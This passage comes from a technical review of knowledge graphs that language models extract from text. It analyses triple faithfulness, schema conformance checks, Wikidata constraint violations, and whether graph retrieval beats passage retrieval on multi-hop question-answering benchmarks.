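Passage retrieval scored slightly higher than the original graph system with human-annotated triples, which got 11.7% on CDR-QA and 18.3% on DocRED-QA. With the improved settings, even GPT-4o mini's triples probably beat passages on CDR-QA, at 28.0%. Their 21.1% on DocRED-QA is too close to the passage score to tell which did better. The improved graph system also had some outside information, because its template includes definitions of the entities from reference sources such as a medical dictionary.

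### Facts the model adds from memory

A model can add true facts that its source does not state, as in Tiwari and colleagues' Einstein example. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) looked for such additions in graphs built from medical abstracts about diabetes.

Researchers compared two ways of building a medical knowledge graph. In one, they prompted Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, to extract triples, and kept those that used one of 28 medical relations. In the other, they trained GraphMERT, a model with 80 million parameters, on medical abstracts and about 28,500 triples from an established medical vocabulary. GraphMERT receives a passage, a subject and a relation, and predicts words for the object. Qwen3-32B then combines these words into a medical term.

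A judge model read each triple with its source text and accepted or rejected it. The judge also had to reject malformed or uninformative triples, so the scores reflect a stricter test than whether each triple was faithful to its source.

| Source of triples | Accepted by Qwen3-32B | Accepted by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GraphMERT | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| Prompted Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| Prompted Qwen3-14B | 46.4% | 62.4% |
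| Prompted Grok 4 Fast | 79.4% | 73.3% |

Qwen3-32B rejected most of its own triples. Belova and colleagues conclude that people should avoid graphs made by language models in high-stakes fields such as medicine. Their results for Grok 4 Fast, a much larger model, don't support so broad a warning. Grok scored higher than GraphMERT when Qwen3-32B was the judge. GraphMERT scored higher when Gemini was the judge, but Gemini gave no verdict on 18.7% of Grok's triples, and these counted as failures. Of the triples it did judge, Gemini accepted about 90% of Grok's and 81% of GraphMERT's.

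To look for triples that came from background knowledge instead of the text, Belova and colleagues changed the judge's instructions. The first version required support from the text, and the second also allowed triples that are generally true. After invalid triples were removed, the change raised the acceptance rate from 55.6% to 71.9% for Qwen3-32B's graph, but only from 76.9% to 80.2% for GraphMERT's. The researchers infer that Qwen3-32B relies heavily on background knowledge when it extracts triples.

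If so, roughly one in six of its remaining triples was something the judge rated as true but could not find in the text. The exact share is uncertain, because Qwen3-32B was also the judge and may have been biased toward accepting its own claims. Before invalid triples were removed, the rise was only about eight points. Triples that are missing from the text are a particular problem for verification, because a checker who follows the provenance link will reach an abstract that doesn't contain the fact. If the fact is wrong, the graph attributes the model's error to that abstract.

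Other additions were plainly wrong. Qwen3-32B wrote (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area), as if "site" meant a place, but the relation refers to a part of the body. It also linked diabetes to mammography as a method, apparently because one abstract mentioned both. GraphMERT sometimes left terms unfinished, as when it linked gestational diabetes to "twin" instead of "twin pregnancy", and sometimes overstated causes. One of its triples lists diabetes as a cause of tuberculosis, but diabetes only raises the risk.

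Some developers deliberately add facts that the source texts don't state. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a graph that began with 8,000 extracted triples. Two language models reviewed each one, and the developers kept the 6,157 that both accepted. They then used GraphMERT to predict relations that the texts only imply, and reviewed the predictions the same way. The finished graph has 19,755 triples, so more than two-thirds of it came from prediction. Agreement between two models may show that a predicted triple is plausible, but a checker still has no source sentence that states it.

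### How errors add up over several triples

Trivedi and colleagues' formula for multi-step questions also applies to chains of triples. If a share *p* of triples is faithful and errors are independent, all *k* triples in a chain are faithful with probability *p^k*. In Shi and colleagues' audit, 97.6% of triples had no problem, so a chain of four would be entirely faithful about 91% of the time (0.976^4). With the 79.4% that Grok 4 Fast scored under Belova and colleagues' stricter test, the figure would be about 40%.

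Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Belova and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B repeated the same malformed triples across different texts. If errors cluster around certain relations, the formula will underestimate accuracy for chains that avoid those relations and overestimate it for chains that use them.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how often missing facts break a chain. If each fact has an 86% chance of being retrievable from the graph, as in Wikontic's best MINE-1 result, all four facts in a chain will be available only about 55% of the time. The figures for missing and false facts come from different texts and models, but they suggest that missing facts break more chains. When a fact is missing, the model may fill the gap from memory and still give the right answer, but the triples shown with that answer will not fully support it.

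## Which errors does a schema catch, and which does it miss?

A schema check catches the reversed triple (Christopher Nolan, director, Inception) because the subject of "director" must be a work. But it misses a false triple whose types are correct, such as (Titanic, director, Christopher Nolan), which is false because James Cameron directed the film.

Stricter rules would not help much. *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) describes another Wikidata rule, which requires a director to have an occupation from an approved list. That rule could catch a triple that names a footballer as the director of *Titanic*, but it would miss one that names Nolan, because he is a film director. A rule allowing one director per film would flag *Titanic* if the graph also named Cameron, but it wouldn't show which triple was wrong, and it would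 flag every film with two directors.

The result also depends on the types the model assigned earlier. If it classified *Titanic* as a ship, the true triple (Titanic, director, James Cameron) would fail the schema check.

### What Wikontic's 96.5% measures

Chepurova and colleagues measured schema conformance on the same 80 MuSiQue questions they used for answer coverage. They tested Wikontic with and without its schema stage, which maps types and relations to Wikidata's.

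| Version of Wikontic | Schema conformance | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Without the schema stage | 15.2% | 97.5% |
| Full program, dropping triples that break the schema | 100% | 93.8% |

Much of the rise in schema conformance from 15.2% to 96.5% probably comes from matching Wikidata's vocabulary. For example, (Nolan, directed, Inception) fails because Wikidata's name for the relation is "director". Using one name for each relation is useful, and the schema stage also made Wikontic's answers more accurate. But the rise in conformance doesn't show that the graph contains fewer false facts.

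Dropping the remaining 3.5% of triples lowered answer coverage from 77 questions to 75. A difference of two questions is too small to estimate how much coverage a larger graph would lose, but removing triples cannot raise coverage.

The 96.5% is also somewhat circular, because the final check uses the same schema that supplied the model's list of permitted relations. Any program that always kept to the list would score 100%, even if it picked relations at random and stored Nolan as a cast member of *Inception* instead of its director.

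The 3.5% therefore mostly measures how often the model departed from the options it was given, not how often it got facts wrong. Chepurova and colleagues conclude that the low figure minimizes "the need for manual correction", but this is true only of corrections to types and relation names.

### Schemas that come from the documents

The circularity is worse when a model derives the schema from the documents it will later extract from. In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of schema on annual reports from Volvo and Elekta. They wrote one schema by hand from the Volvo report and applied it to both companies. For the other kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each report a few sentences at a time and added the types and relations it needed, so each report had its own schema.

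With these induced schemas, every triple that Gemini and Llama 4 Maverick extracted conformed. With the manual schema, Gemini still reached 100%, but Llama fell to 92.7% on the Volvo report and 89.4% on Elekta's. Wesslund and colleagues argue that the induced schemas are more compact and easier for a model to follow. They may be, but a schema built from a report should also have a relation for almost anything in it, so perfect conformance is not much of an achievement. Their test also ignores types and checks only that the relation is on the list, so a triple with its subject and object reversed, such as (Christopher Nolan, director, Inception), would pass if "director" were listed.

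They measured hallucination separately, by checking whether each triple's subject and object appear in the source passage. One of their example passages gives net cash as "SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn", driven largely by investing activities. Financial reports usually put the previous year's figure in brackets. The first two triples below are their own examples, and the third is an error that both tests would miss.

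| Triple | Relation on the list? | Subject and object in the text? | True to the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Net cash, driven by, investing activities) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (Net cash, has value, SEK 27.2 bn) | Yes | No | No |
| (Net cash, has value, SEK 27.5 bn) | Yes | Yes | No, this is last year's figure |

Wesslund and colleagues also report "relation hallucination", which is the share of triples whose relation is not on the list. It was 10.6% for Llama on Elekta's report, where conformance was 89.4%. Such a triple can still be faithful to the text, as the first row shows.

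The other hallucination rates depend heavily on how the program compares words. With Gemini and the manual schema, an exact text search failed to find 65.2% of subjects in the Volvo passages. Most of these failures were false alarms, often because Gemini had replaced a pronoun with a name. When a language model reviewed the failed matches, the rate fell to 1.6%. The researchers checked only ten of its decisions by hand, and they did not measure how many facts the extraction missed.

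Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, tested whether a closed schema leads to better answers than an open one. They built graphs from the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a list of security risks from the nonprofit OWASP. The closed schema used seven entity types and six relations from a published ontology of AI risks. With the open schema, the model made up its own labels and reused earlier ones where they fitted.

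Five models each built both kinds of graph and answered 42 questions. GPT-4.1 mini then rated the answers from 1 to 5. The open schema scored higher for three models, by 0.04 to 0.12 points, and the closed schema scored higher for the other two, by 0.04 and 0.08. These margins are too small to show that either schema is better, especially since each model built its graphs only once. The models also received the original passages behind the retrieved entities, so they could have answered well even if the graph was poor.

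The closed and open schemas would still differ as tools for checking. Under the closed schema, 47% to 57% of entities were "risk controls", so a type rule would not catch one risk control swapped for another. Under the open schema, a model created 47 types, many for a single entity, and a rule based on one example gives a program little basis for telling a mistake from a new kind of fact.

### What a missing fact means

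A checker also needs a policy on claims that the graph doesn't contain. It can count them as false (a closed-world reading) or as unknown (an open-world reading).

Suppose a schema requires directors to be human, and a graph contains (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan) but no type for Nolan. A strict closed-world check flags the triple because the graph doesn't list Nolan as a human. Open-world software instead uses the rule to infer that he is human.

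Under the open-world reading, the software can also accept the reversed triple, (Christopher Nolan, director, Inception). It would infer that Nolan is a work as well as a human, and would find a contradiction only if the schema also had a disjointness rule stating that nothing can be both. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, consider these rules among the most important for finding errors. They used database queries to trace Wikidata's violations to the "culprits" that cause them.

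OWL, a standard web language for describing schemas, uses the open-world reading. But as *Semantic Web* (2024) explains, rules written as database queries, or as templates that the data must fit, use the closed-world reading. The same triple can therefore pass one checker and fail another.

The choice of reading also affects answers. If a user asks whether Nolan directed a certain film and the graph has no such triple, a closed-world system answers "no". This is risky for a graph extracted from text. Even in Wikontic's best MINE-1 result, 14% of the facts failed the test, and the documents may not have covered the film. "No record" would be a safer answer.

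### How often Wikidata breaks its own rules

Wikidata contains millions of statements that break its constraints. In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) checked a copy from January 2021. The violation rate for constraints on subject type was 0.08% for mandatory constraints, 0.76% for ordinary ones and 20.29% for suggestions.

In their study of repairs, Ferranti and colleagues found that subject type violations in Wikidata rose from 3.1 million in 2019 to 34.3 million in 2023, or about 3.5 for every 100 statements that such a constraint covers. Object type violations rose from 636,000 to 27.6 million over the same period, or about 11 per 100. Wikidata also had far more constraints by 2023, and its editors kept changing them.

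By this measure, Wikontic's graphs break Wikidata's rules less often than Wikidata does, with only 3.5% of their triples failing on either subject or object. This doesn't make them more accurate, because Wikontic picks relations to fit the rules, while Wikidata's editors can record a fact first and resolve any conflict with the rules later.

Ferranti and colleagues then looked at how 2.6 million subject type violations from 2019 had disappeared by 2023. Deleting the statement accounted for only 4% of the repairs, and adding a type to the item for 12%. Changes to the schema accounted for far more. Editors replaced the types that a constraint allowed (63%), allowed additional types (31%) or extended the hierarchy of types (35%). These figures show that a violation is weak evidence of a false fact. They don't measure how often editors blamed the rule, because the shares overlap and one change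 to a rule can resolve thousands of violations at once.

Between 2019 and 2023, editors added eight occupations to the approved list for directors and removed one. These changes cleared 288,000 violations and created 236,000 new ones. Shenoy and colleagues also found a mismatch between rule and use in the property "towards", which was meant for transport stops. Editors had also used it to record the direction of blood flow in veins, so correct statements about anatomy broke the rule.

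Type checks also rely on editors distinguishing individual things from kinds of thing. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) identifies confusion between the two as a pervasive problem. Shenoy and colleagues found about 444,000 cases in which editors had replaced "subclass of" with "instance of". For example, Wikidata once listed Chemical Markup Language as a kind of markup language rather than a particular one. A true fact about an item with this mistake will fail a constraint that accepts only instances.

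Even the number of violations depends on how a programmer interprets the rules. In their earlier study of Wikidata's constraints, Ferranti and colleagues compared the results of their own queries with Wikidata's official reports. The reports listed more than 5,000 places as violations for having several figures for male population. But 4,841 of these places had one figure marked as preferred, which Ferranti and colleagues interpret the rule as allowing.

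### Using a schema to check answers

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tested how well schemas detect wrong answers. Language models answered each question about an existing knowledge graph by writing a database query, running it and reporting the result. A checker compared the query and its results with a schema, and the model got one more try if the checker flagged a violation.

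They illustrate the possible outcomes with invented rules about Dublin. In this schema, only people have birth dates and no city is a person.

| Question | What the model's query looks up | What the checker does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flags it, because a city can't have a birth date | Caught error |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flags it, because the schema doesn't list "population" | False alarm |
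| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Passes it, because all the types fit | Missed error |

The main experiment used UniProt, a public protein database, with schemas from three sources. The first was the curated schema that UniProt's maintainers publish. The second was a data-derived schema, for which a program recorded which types each relation joins and allowed any pattern that occurs at least five times. The third source was Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote three drafts from a summary of the data and three from a masked version of that summary. The masked version replaced names with codes so that the model couldn't easily copy UniProt's schema from memory.

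Seven models each answered 210 questions three times, and 3,383 of their answers contained a query that the checkers could test. About 15.5% of these answers were wrong. The catch rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that a checker flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flagged. The last two columns show the results when the model tried again.

| Source of the check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged wrong answers fixed | Flagged correct answers corrupted |
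|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated schema | 18.9% | 16.8% | 28.3% | 1.0% |
| Data-derived schema | 8.2% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Model-written, draft 1 | 6.7% | 3.2% | 11.4% | 24.2% |
| Model-written, draft 2 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Model-written, draft 3 | 43.4% | 24.3% | 30.8% | 6.0% |
| Model-written, masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| No schema, flags empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% | 15.4% | 0.0% |

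The curated schema flagged correct answers at almost the same rate as wrong ones. Because most answers were correct, only 17.1% of its flags were on wrong answers. Flagging at random would have achieved 15.5%, and the 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. The data-derived schema did better, at 29.9%, but it missed more than nine in ten wrong answers. The model-written drafts varied so much that one draft's results are of little use in predicting the next's.

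Retrying after a curated flag still helped slightly, fixing 28 wrong answers and making 5 correct ones wrong, because the models usually kept their correct answers. The message for these retries included the rule that the model's query had broken. When Orzechowski and colleagues replaced it with "Please re-check your answer", the retry fixed 20.2% of the flagged wrong answers and made 0.2% of the correct ones wrong. They found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two messages, so much of the benefit may come from having a second try.

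They also had each model judge its own answers, given the question, the query and the results. This caught 40.3% of wrong answers, with a false-alarm rate of 16.2%. Unlike a schema, a judge can detect that a query answers a different question from the one asked. But acting on its flags fixed 40 answers and corrupted 83.

Orzechowski and colleagues planted faults in correct queries to see which errors each schema can detect. The curated schema caught 77% of invented identifiers and 55% of swaps between items of different types. It caught only 3% of swaps between items of the same type, which is the kind of error in the *Titanic* triple. It caught none of the 245 changes of meaning, such as asking for the smallest value instead of the largest.

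Many of the planted faults made the query return nothing, so a checker could find them without a schema. Flagging empty results caught 79% of the faults, more than any single schema did, and raised no false alarms. The models' real mistakes were harder to find because the faulty queries almost always returned plausible results.

The curated schema's false alarms had two main causes. Two reviewers examined 32 of them from four public graphs and agreed on the cause in 28 cases. In 17, the schema didn't list a term that the data uses, as in the Dublin population example. The other 11 came from treating missing information as false, under a closed-world reading. UniProt's schema also contradicts its data in places. For one property, it requires a type of decimal number, but all 139 values are integers.

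In one private graph, most of the data used different names from the schema. The curated check flagged 56% to 73% of correct answers on this graph, depending on the model. After an expert spent three hours matching the names, it flagged 70% to 85%, perhaps because more of the rules applied.

The results depend partly on the questions, which a program generated from the graph. On a separate set of human-written UniProt questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 12% correctly, and the curated schema's flags beat random flags by 8.7 points. On similar questions about Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, the schema's flags did no better than random ones.

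These checks apply to queries over existing graphs, not to triples that a model has extracted from text, so the rates don't apply to Wikontic. Terms missing from the schema should cause fewer false alarms there, since Wikontic takes its relations from the schema. Same-type errors would still be hard to catch, because a type rule can't distinguish Nolan from Cameron in either a query or a triple. Deriving the schema from the data would also be riskier for an extracted graph, because repeated mistakes could become rules, as with AutoOntic.

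Another result bears on the circularity in Wikontic's score. In some runs, the models' prompt also included a schema. The share of wrong answers that the curated check caught was 14 points lower when the models had seen the curated schema than when they had seen the data-derived one. The models may have used the curated rules to avoid the mistakes those rules can detect, leaving mostly errors that fit the schema.

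## Do graphs answer multi-hop questions more accurately than passages?

Published scores for triples-only retrieval conflict sharply. On HotpotQA, Chepurova and colleagues report an F1 of 76.0 for Wikontic with GPT-4.1, higher than several systems that read the original text. Han and colleagues tested triples-only retrieval on the same benchmark and got 25.0 with Llama 3.1 8B and 30.7 with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 60.0 and 63.9 for plain passage retrieval. Wikontic's score suggests that triples can replace the text, but Han and colleagues' results suggest that triples leave out most of what a model needs.

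### Why the two results differ

To compare retrieval methods fairly, Han and colleagues gave each one the same chunk size, embedding model and answering models where they could. For triples-only retrieval they used LlamaIndex, an open-source toolkit. It finds the question's entities in the graph and collects the triples within a few links of them. This setup differs from Wikontic's in at least five ways.

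| Difference | Wikontic | LlamaIndex test | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 | Wikontic still scores 67.4 with Llama 3.3 70B |
| Extracting model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o mini | Wikontic still scores 65.8 with GPT-4o mini |
| Text to search | Probably ten paragraphs per question | One collection for 1,000 questions | Not measured |
| Subquestions | Up to five | None | 12.5 points on MuSiQue |
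| Scoring | Accepts aliases from the graph | Ordinary F1 | Up to 5.9 points on MuSiQue |

The choice of language model explains only a small part of the gap. Wikontic still scores 37 points higher when it uses Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to the larger model that Han and colleagues used. They built their graph with GPT-4o mini, and Wikontic also does well with that model.

Answer coverage explains much more. Han and colleagues found that only 65.8% of the answers appeared as entities in their HotpotQA graph. The search missed many of those, so the retrieved triples contained the answer to just 39.2% of the questions, compared with 88.6% for retrieved passages. Dividing the 70B model's F1 by these shares gives about 0.78 for triples and 0.72 for passages. The calculation is rough, because F1 gives partial credit and a model can answer from memory. But it suggests that Llama could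 use the triples when they contained the answer, and that extraction and search caused most of the failures.

The amount of text searched probably also matters a great deal. Han and colleagues pooled the ten paragraphs supplied with each of their 1,000 questions into one collection. Chepurova and colleagues don't say outright how they divided the text, but the small size of Wikontic's MuSiQue graphs suggests they built a separate graph for each question. If they did the same for HotpotQA, Wikontic searched roughly a thousandth as much text for each question. In a graph that small, even a poor search method will often retrieve facts close to the answer.

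The LlamaIndex test may also have used harder questions. Han and colleagues chose only difficult "bridge" questions, in which the system must identify an entity that the question doesn't name, such as the singer Andrew Wood in the question about Mother Love Bone.

Wikontic's scoring is more lenient than ordinary F1. If the model's answer matches an entity in the graph, all of that entity's aliases count as candidate answers. This is fair when the model writes "NYC" and the accepted answer is "New York City". But the aliases come from Wikontic's own name matching, so if it had wrongly merged Jonathan Nolan with Christopher Nolan, either name could be accepted in place of the other. The 5.9 points in the table are an upper estimate of how much this scoring adds, because the version without aliases probably also found fewer entities when searching.

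Poor triples can be worse than none. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced HippoRAG 2, tested Llama 3.3 70B without any evidence on a different sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The model scored 47.3, compared with 30.7 for Llama 3.1 70B with LlamaIndex's triples. An example from Han and colleagues shows how this can happen. The model was asked when the civil war in which the Bolsheviks defeated Alexander Kerensky ended. The triples lacked the date, and the model replied "Insufficient Information" when it might well have known the answer. F1 gives that reply no credit, but for a user who wants checkable answers it is better than an unsupported date.

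### Wikontic against systems that read the text

The table compares Wikontic with some of the systems in Chepurova and colleagues' results. HOLMES also builds a graph with qualifiers, but unlike Wikontic it still relies on the source text. In the last two rows, GPT-4 receives either all the paragraphs supplied with a question or only those needed for the answer.

| System | Model | MuSiQue F1 | HotpotQA F1 |
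|---|---|---|---|
| Wikontic | GPT-4.1 | 59.8 | 76.0 |
| Wikontic | GPT-4o mini | 53.3 | 65.8 |
| Wikontic | Llama 3.3 70B | 49.7 | 67.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6 | 75.5 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | GPT-4o mini | 53.5 | 63.3 |
| AriGraph | GPT-4o mini | 47.9 | 68.0 |
| HOLMES | GPT-4 | 58.0 | 78.0 |
| All paragraphs | GPT-4 | 42.7 | 68.4 |
| Only the needed paragraphs | GPT-4 | 56.0 | 73.8 |

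Many of the systems that Wikontic beats used GPT-4, a 2023 model, while Wikontic's best scores come from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. Wikontic with GPT-4.1 also beats GPT-4 when GPT-4 is given exactly the right paragraphs. A graph extracted from those paragraphs can't contain more of the relevant facts than the paragraphs themselves, so this lead must come from something else, such as the newer model, the subquestions or the scoring.

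Wikontic loses its lead with GPT-4o mini. It ties with Microsoft's GraphRAG on MuSiQue, and on HotpotQA it scores between GraphRAG and AriGraph, whose scores come from only 200 questions. None of the comparisons includes plain passage retrieval with GPT-4.1, so they can't show whether triples are better than passages for that model.

The closest like-for-like comparison is with HippoRAG 2, which also used Llama 3.3 but reads passages. Wikontic scored higher on MuSiQue (49.7 against 48.6) and lower on HotpotQA (67.4 against 75.5). With 1,000 questions per dataset, the 1.1-point lead on MuSiQue could easily be chance, but the 8.1-point gap on HotpotQA is unlikely to be.

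Even this comparison may favour Wikontic. In their own tests, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had HippoRAG 2 search 11,656 passages for MuSiQue and 9,811 for HotpotQA. If the HippoRAG 2 scores in the table come from that setup, and Wikontic had a small graph for each question, HippoRAG 2 matched Wikontic on one dataset and beat it on the other despite a much harder search.

Wikontic may do relatively better on MuSiQue because MuSiQue's questions are chains of single-fact questions, each close in form to a triple. HotpotQA's crowd workers could ask about any detail in a paragraph, including details that an extraction program would leave out.

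Without evidence, Llama scored 26.1 on MuSiQue and 47.3 on HotpotQA. With Wikontic's triples, its scores rose to 49.7 and 67.4. The triples seem to add at least 20 points on both datasets, although part of that gain comes from the subquestions and the alias scoring.

### Which parts of Wikontic matter

Chepurova and colleagues also removed parts of Wikontic one or two at a time and measured the effect on MuSiQue, using GPT-4.1 mini.

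| Version | Exact match | F1 | F1 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 42.6 | 55.9 | – |
| No aliases | 36.5 | 50.0 | 5.9 |
| No schema stage | 36.3 | 48.8 | 7.1 |
| No subquestions | 31.3 | 43.4 | 12.5 |
| No qualifiers | 23.9 | 39.4 | 16.5 |
| No schema stage or name matching | 27.0 | 36.9 | 19.0 |

Removing the schema stage lowers the score by 7.1 points, even though answer coverage rises slightly. The stage therefore probably helps by making types and relation names consistent, which makes facts easier to find, rather than by keeping more facts. Removing name matching as well lowers the score by another 11.9 points, presumably because facts about one entity end up scattered among several nodes.

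Removing the qualifiers, which hold dates, places and similar details, lowers scores more than any other single change. The paper's text gives the loss as 15.7 points of F1 and 15.9 of exact match, but the figures in its table give 16.5 and 18.7. The lack of qualifiers may also help explain the low scores with LlamaIndex, because the triples in that test had only a subject, a relation and an object.

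Subquestions account for 12.5 points, but a model can break up a question just as easily when it searches passages. A fair test of the graph itself therefore has to use subquestions with both kinds of memory.

### When a graph helps to find passages

Graphs do better when they guide the search and the model still reads text. The table gives Han and colleagues' results with Llama 3.1 70B. Natural Questions is a set of real Google searches that mostly need a single fact. MultiHop-RAG has 2,556 questions about news, and most of them require evidence from two to four articles.

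| Method | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 68.2 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 64.0 | 64.9 | 69.9 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 65.4 | 64.6 | 71.2 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, global search | 55.1 | 47.0 | 65.7 |
| Triples with their source text | 53.9 | 48.8 | 54.6 |
| Triples only | 28.5 | 30.7 | 51.0 |

They conclude that passages are better for single facts and details, while some graph methods are better for multi-hop questions. Their results support the part about details well. On NovelQA, a set of questions about long novels, passages scored 61.3% on minor details and local search scored 51.5%. Global search, which uses only high-level summaries, did far worse than passages on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

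The evidence on multi-hop questions is weaker. The best graph method led by only one point on HotpotQA with the 70B model, and by three points with the 8B model. On NovelQA's multi-hop questions, passage retrieval scored 48.5% and local search scored 46.7%.

Most of local search's lead on MultiHop-RAG comes from questions about the order of events, where the 70B model got 49.1% right with local search and 25.7% with passages. Passages were slightly ahead, 94.9% to 92.0%, on questions that identify an unnamed entity from several articles. These questions are the most similar to the bridge questions in HotpotQA, which graphs are supposed to suit.

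Better passage search also removed most of graphs' lead on questions about event order. With the 8B model, adding a reranker to passage retrieval raised its accuracy on these questions from 30.7% to 49.6%, close to the 50.6% that local search scored without one. Searching again after each reasoning step raised it to 53.0%. Retrieving as much text as local search helped less, raising passage retrieval's score only to 36.7%. HippoRAG 2 also improved with a reranker and kept a small overall lead, at 72.3% to 69.9%.

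Passages and graphs often fail on different questions. The 8B model answered 13.6% of the MultiHop-RAG questions correctly only with local search, and 11.6% only with passages. Giving the 70B model both kinds of evidence raised its overall accuracy to 77.6%, six points above the better of the two alone. The 8B model gained nothing overall from the combination, because it then more often answered questions that the articles don't settle.

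Graph quality also matters, at least for a strong answering model. When GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o mini, local search improved from 71.2% to 75.1% with the 70B model but did not improve with the 8B model. Han and colleagues didn't test triples-only retrieval with the GPT-4o graph.

An answer scored as correct can also rest on bad evidence. Another of their HotpotQA examples asks which early British jet bomber fought in the South West Pacific in the Second World War. The passage system found no answer, while the triples led the model to the expected one, the English Electric Canberra, which an accuracy score counts as a success for the graph. But one triple was about where No. 12 Squadron had fought and the other was about No. 2 Squadron's jets, so together they don't support the answer. The expected answer is also false, since the Canberra was built in the 1950s.

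#### How HippoRAG 2 uses its graph

HippoRAG 2 puts triples and passages in the same graph. Links join each passage to the names in its triples, and join names with similar meanings to each other. For each question, an embedding search finds the closest triples, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank then simulates a random walk along the links. The walk keeps returning to its starting points, which are names from the remaining triples and all of the passages, with more weight on passages closer to the question. The answering model receives the passages that the walk reaches most often.

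For the Mother Love Bone question, a walk that starts at the band can reach Andrew Wood and then the passage about Malfunkshun, even though the question mentions neither. If no triple seems relevant, the program uses an ordinary passage search instead, so a gap in the graph does less harm than it would if the program retrieved only triples.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report that their graph-based method, HippoRAG 2, scores about 7 points higher on average than the best plain passage search on four multi-hop datasets. The gain on HotpotQA seems to be much smaller. HippoRAG 2 scored 75.5 there and 48.6 on MuSiQue, only 2.2 and 3.8 points above GritLM-7B, one of the embedding models they tested without a graph. They also found that every earlier graph or summary method they tried, including Microsoft's GraphRAG, did worse than the strongest plain passage search.

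#### Harder questions and longer chains

In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that question sets such as HotpotQA don't test graphs properly because they only require finding a few separate facts. Their benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, uses medical guidelines and old novels. Its questions range from single facts to "complex reasoning", such as how one character's agreement with another relates to opinions about England's rulers. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and the accuracy score combines similarity in meaning to a reference answer with factual agreement.

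| Method | Novels: facts | Novels: reasoning | Medicine: facts | Medicine: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with a reranker | 60.9% | 42.9% | 64.7% | 58.6% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 66.3% | 62.0% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 49.3% | 50.9% | 38.6% | 47.0% |
| HippoRAG | 52.9% | 38.5% | 56.1% | 55.9% |

The results broadly agree with Han and colleagues' conclusion. Passages do about as well as the best graph method on facts, but HippoRAG 2 does better than passages on reasoning, especially about the novels. The choice of graph method matters as much as whether a graph is used. Of the seven graph and summary methods that Xiang and colleagues tested, five beat passages on reasoning about the novels, but only three did on reasoning about medicine.

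Finding more evidence did not guarantee better answers either. On the reasoning questions about the novels, HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the necessary evidence, the most of any method, but had the lowest accuracy. HippoRAG 2 retrieved 69.8% and had the highest accuracy. The text it retrieved was also much more relevant to the question, so irrelevant text may have made HippoRAG's evidence harder to use.

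The benchmark may favour graphs because Xiang and colleagues turned the documents into networks of related concepts and then wrote questions from parts of those networks. A user's own questions won't necessarily follow the links in such a network.

Graph retrieval doesn't always help with questions that need longer chains of facts, although these are commonly claimed to be its strength. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports that it helped with MuSiQue's two-hop questions but increasingly failed on those with three or four hops. The study's graph search followed only two links, so it often missed facts further along the chain. Graph retrieval also didn't help with questions that compare two entities, because a plain search can look up each one separately.

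### Can repeated search replace the graph?

A graph stores links between facts in advance, but a model can also find them while searching. For example, it can search for Mother Love Bone, read that Andrew Wood was its singer, and then search for Wood. If this works well enough, developers may not need a graph.

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the RAGSearch benchmark. It compared plain passages with five other kinds of memory, including HippoRAG 2, Microsoft's GraphRAG and RAPTOR. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the questions. It received the results of a single search in one setting and could search repeatedly in the others.

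Search-o1 lets the model search whenever its reasoning is missing information, then condenses what it finds. GraphSearch breaks the question into smaller ones, drafts a chain of reasoning, and checks whether the evidence is sufficient. Fan and colleagues also tested Search-R1 and Graph-R1, which use reinforcement learning to train the model to search passages and graphs, respectively.

The table shows the average percentage of responses that contained the correct answer on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The graph column shows the best score among the five other memories on each dataset.

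| Way of searching | Passages | Best graph method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 points |
| Search-o1 | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 points |
| GraphSearch | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 points |
| Trained to search | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 points |

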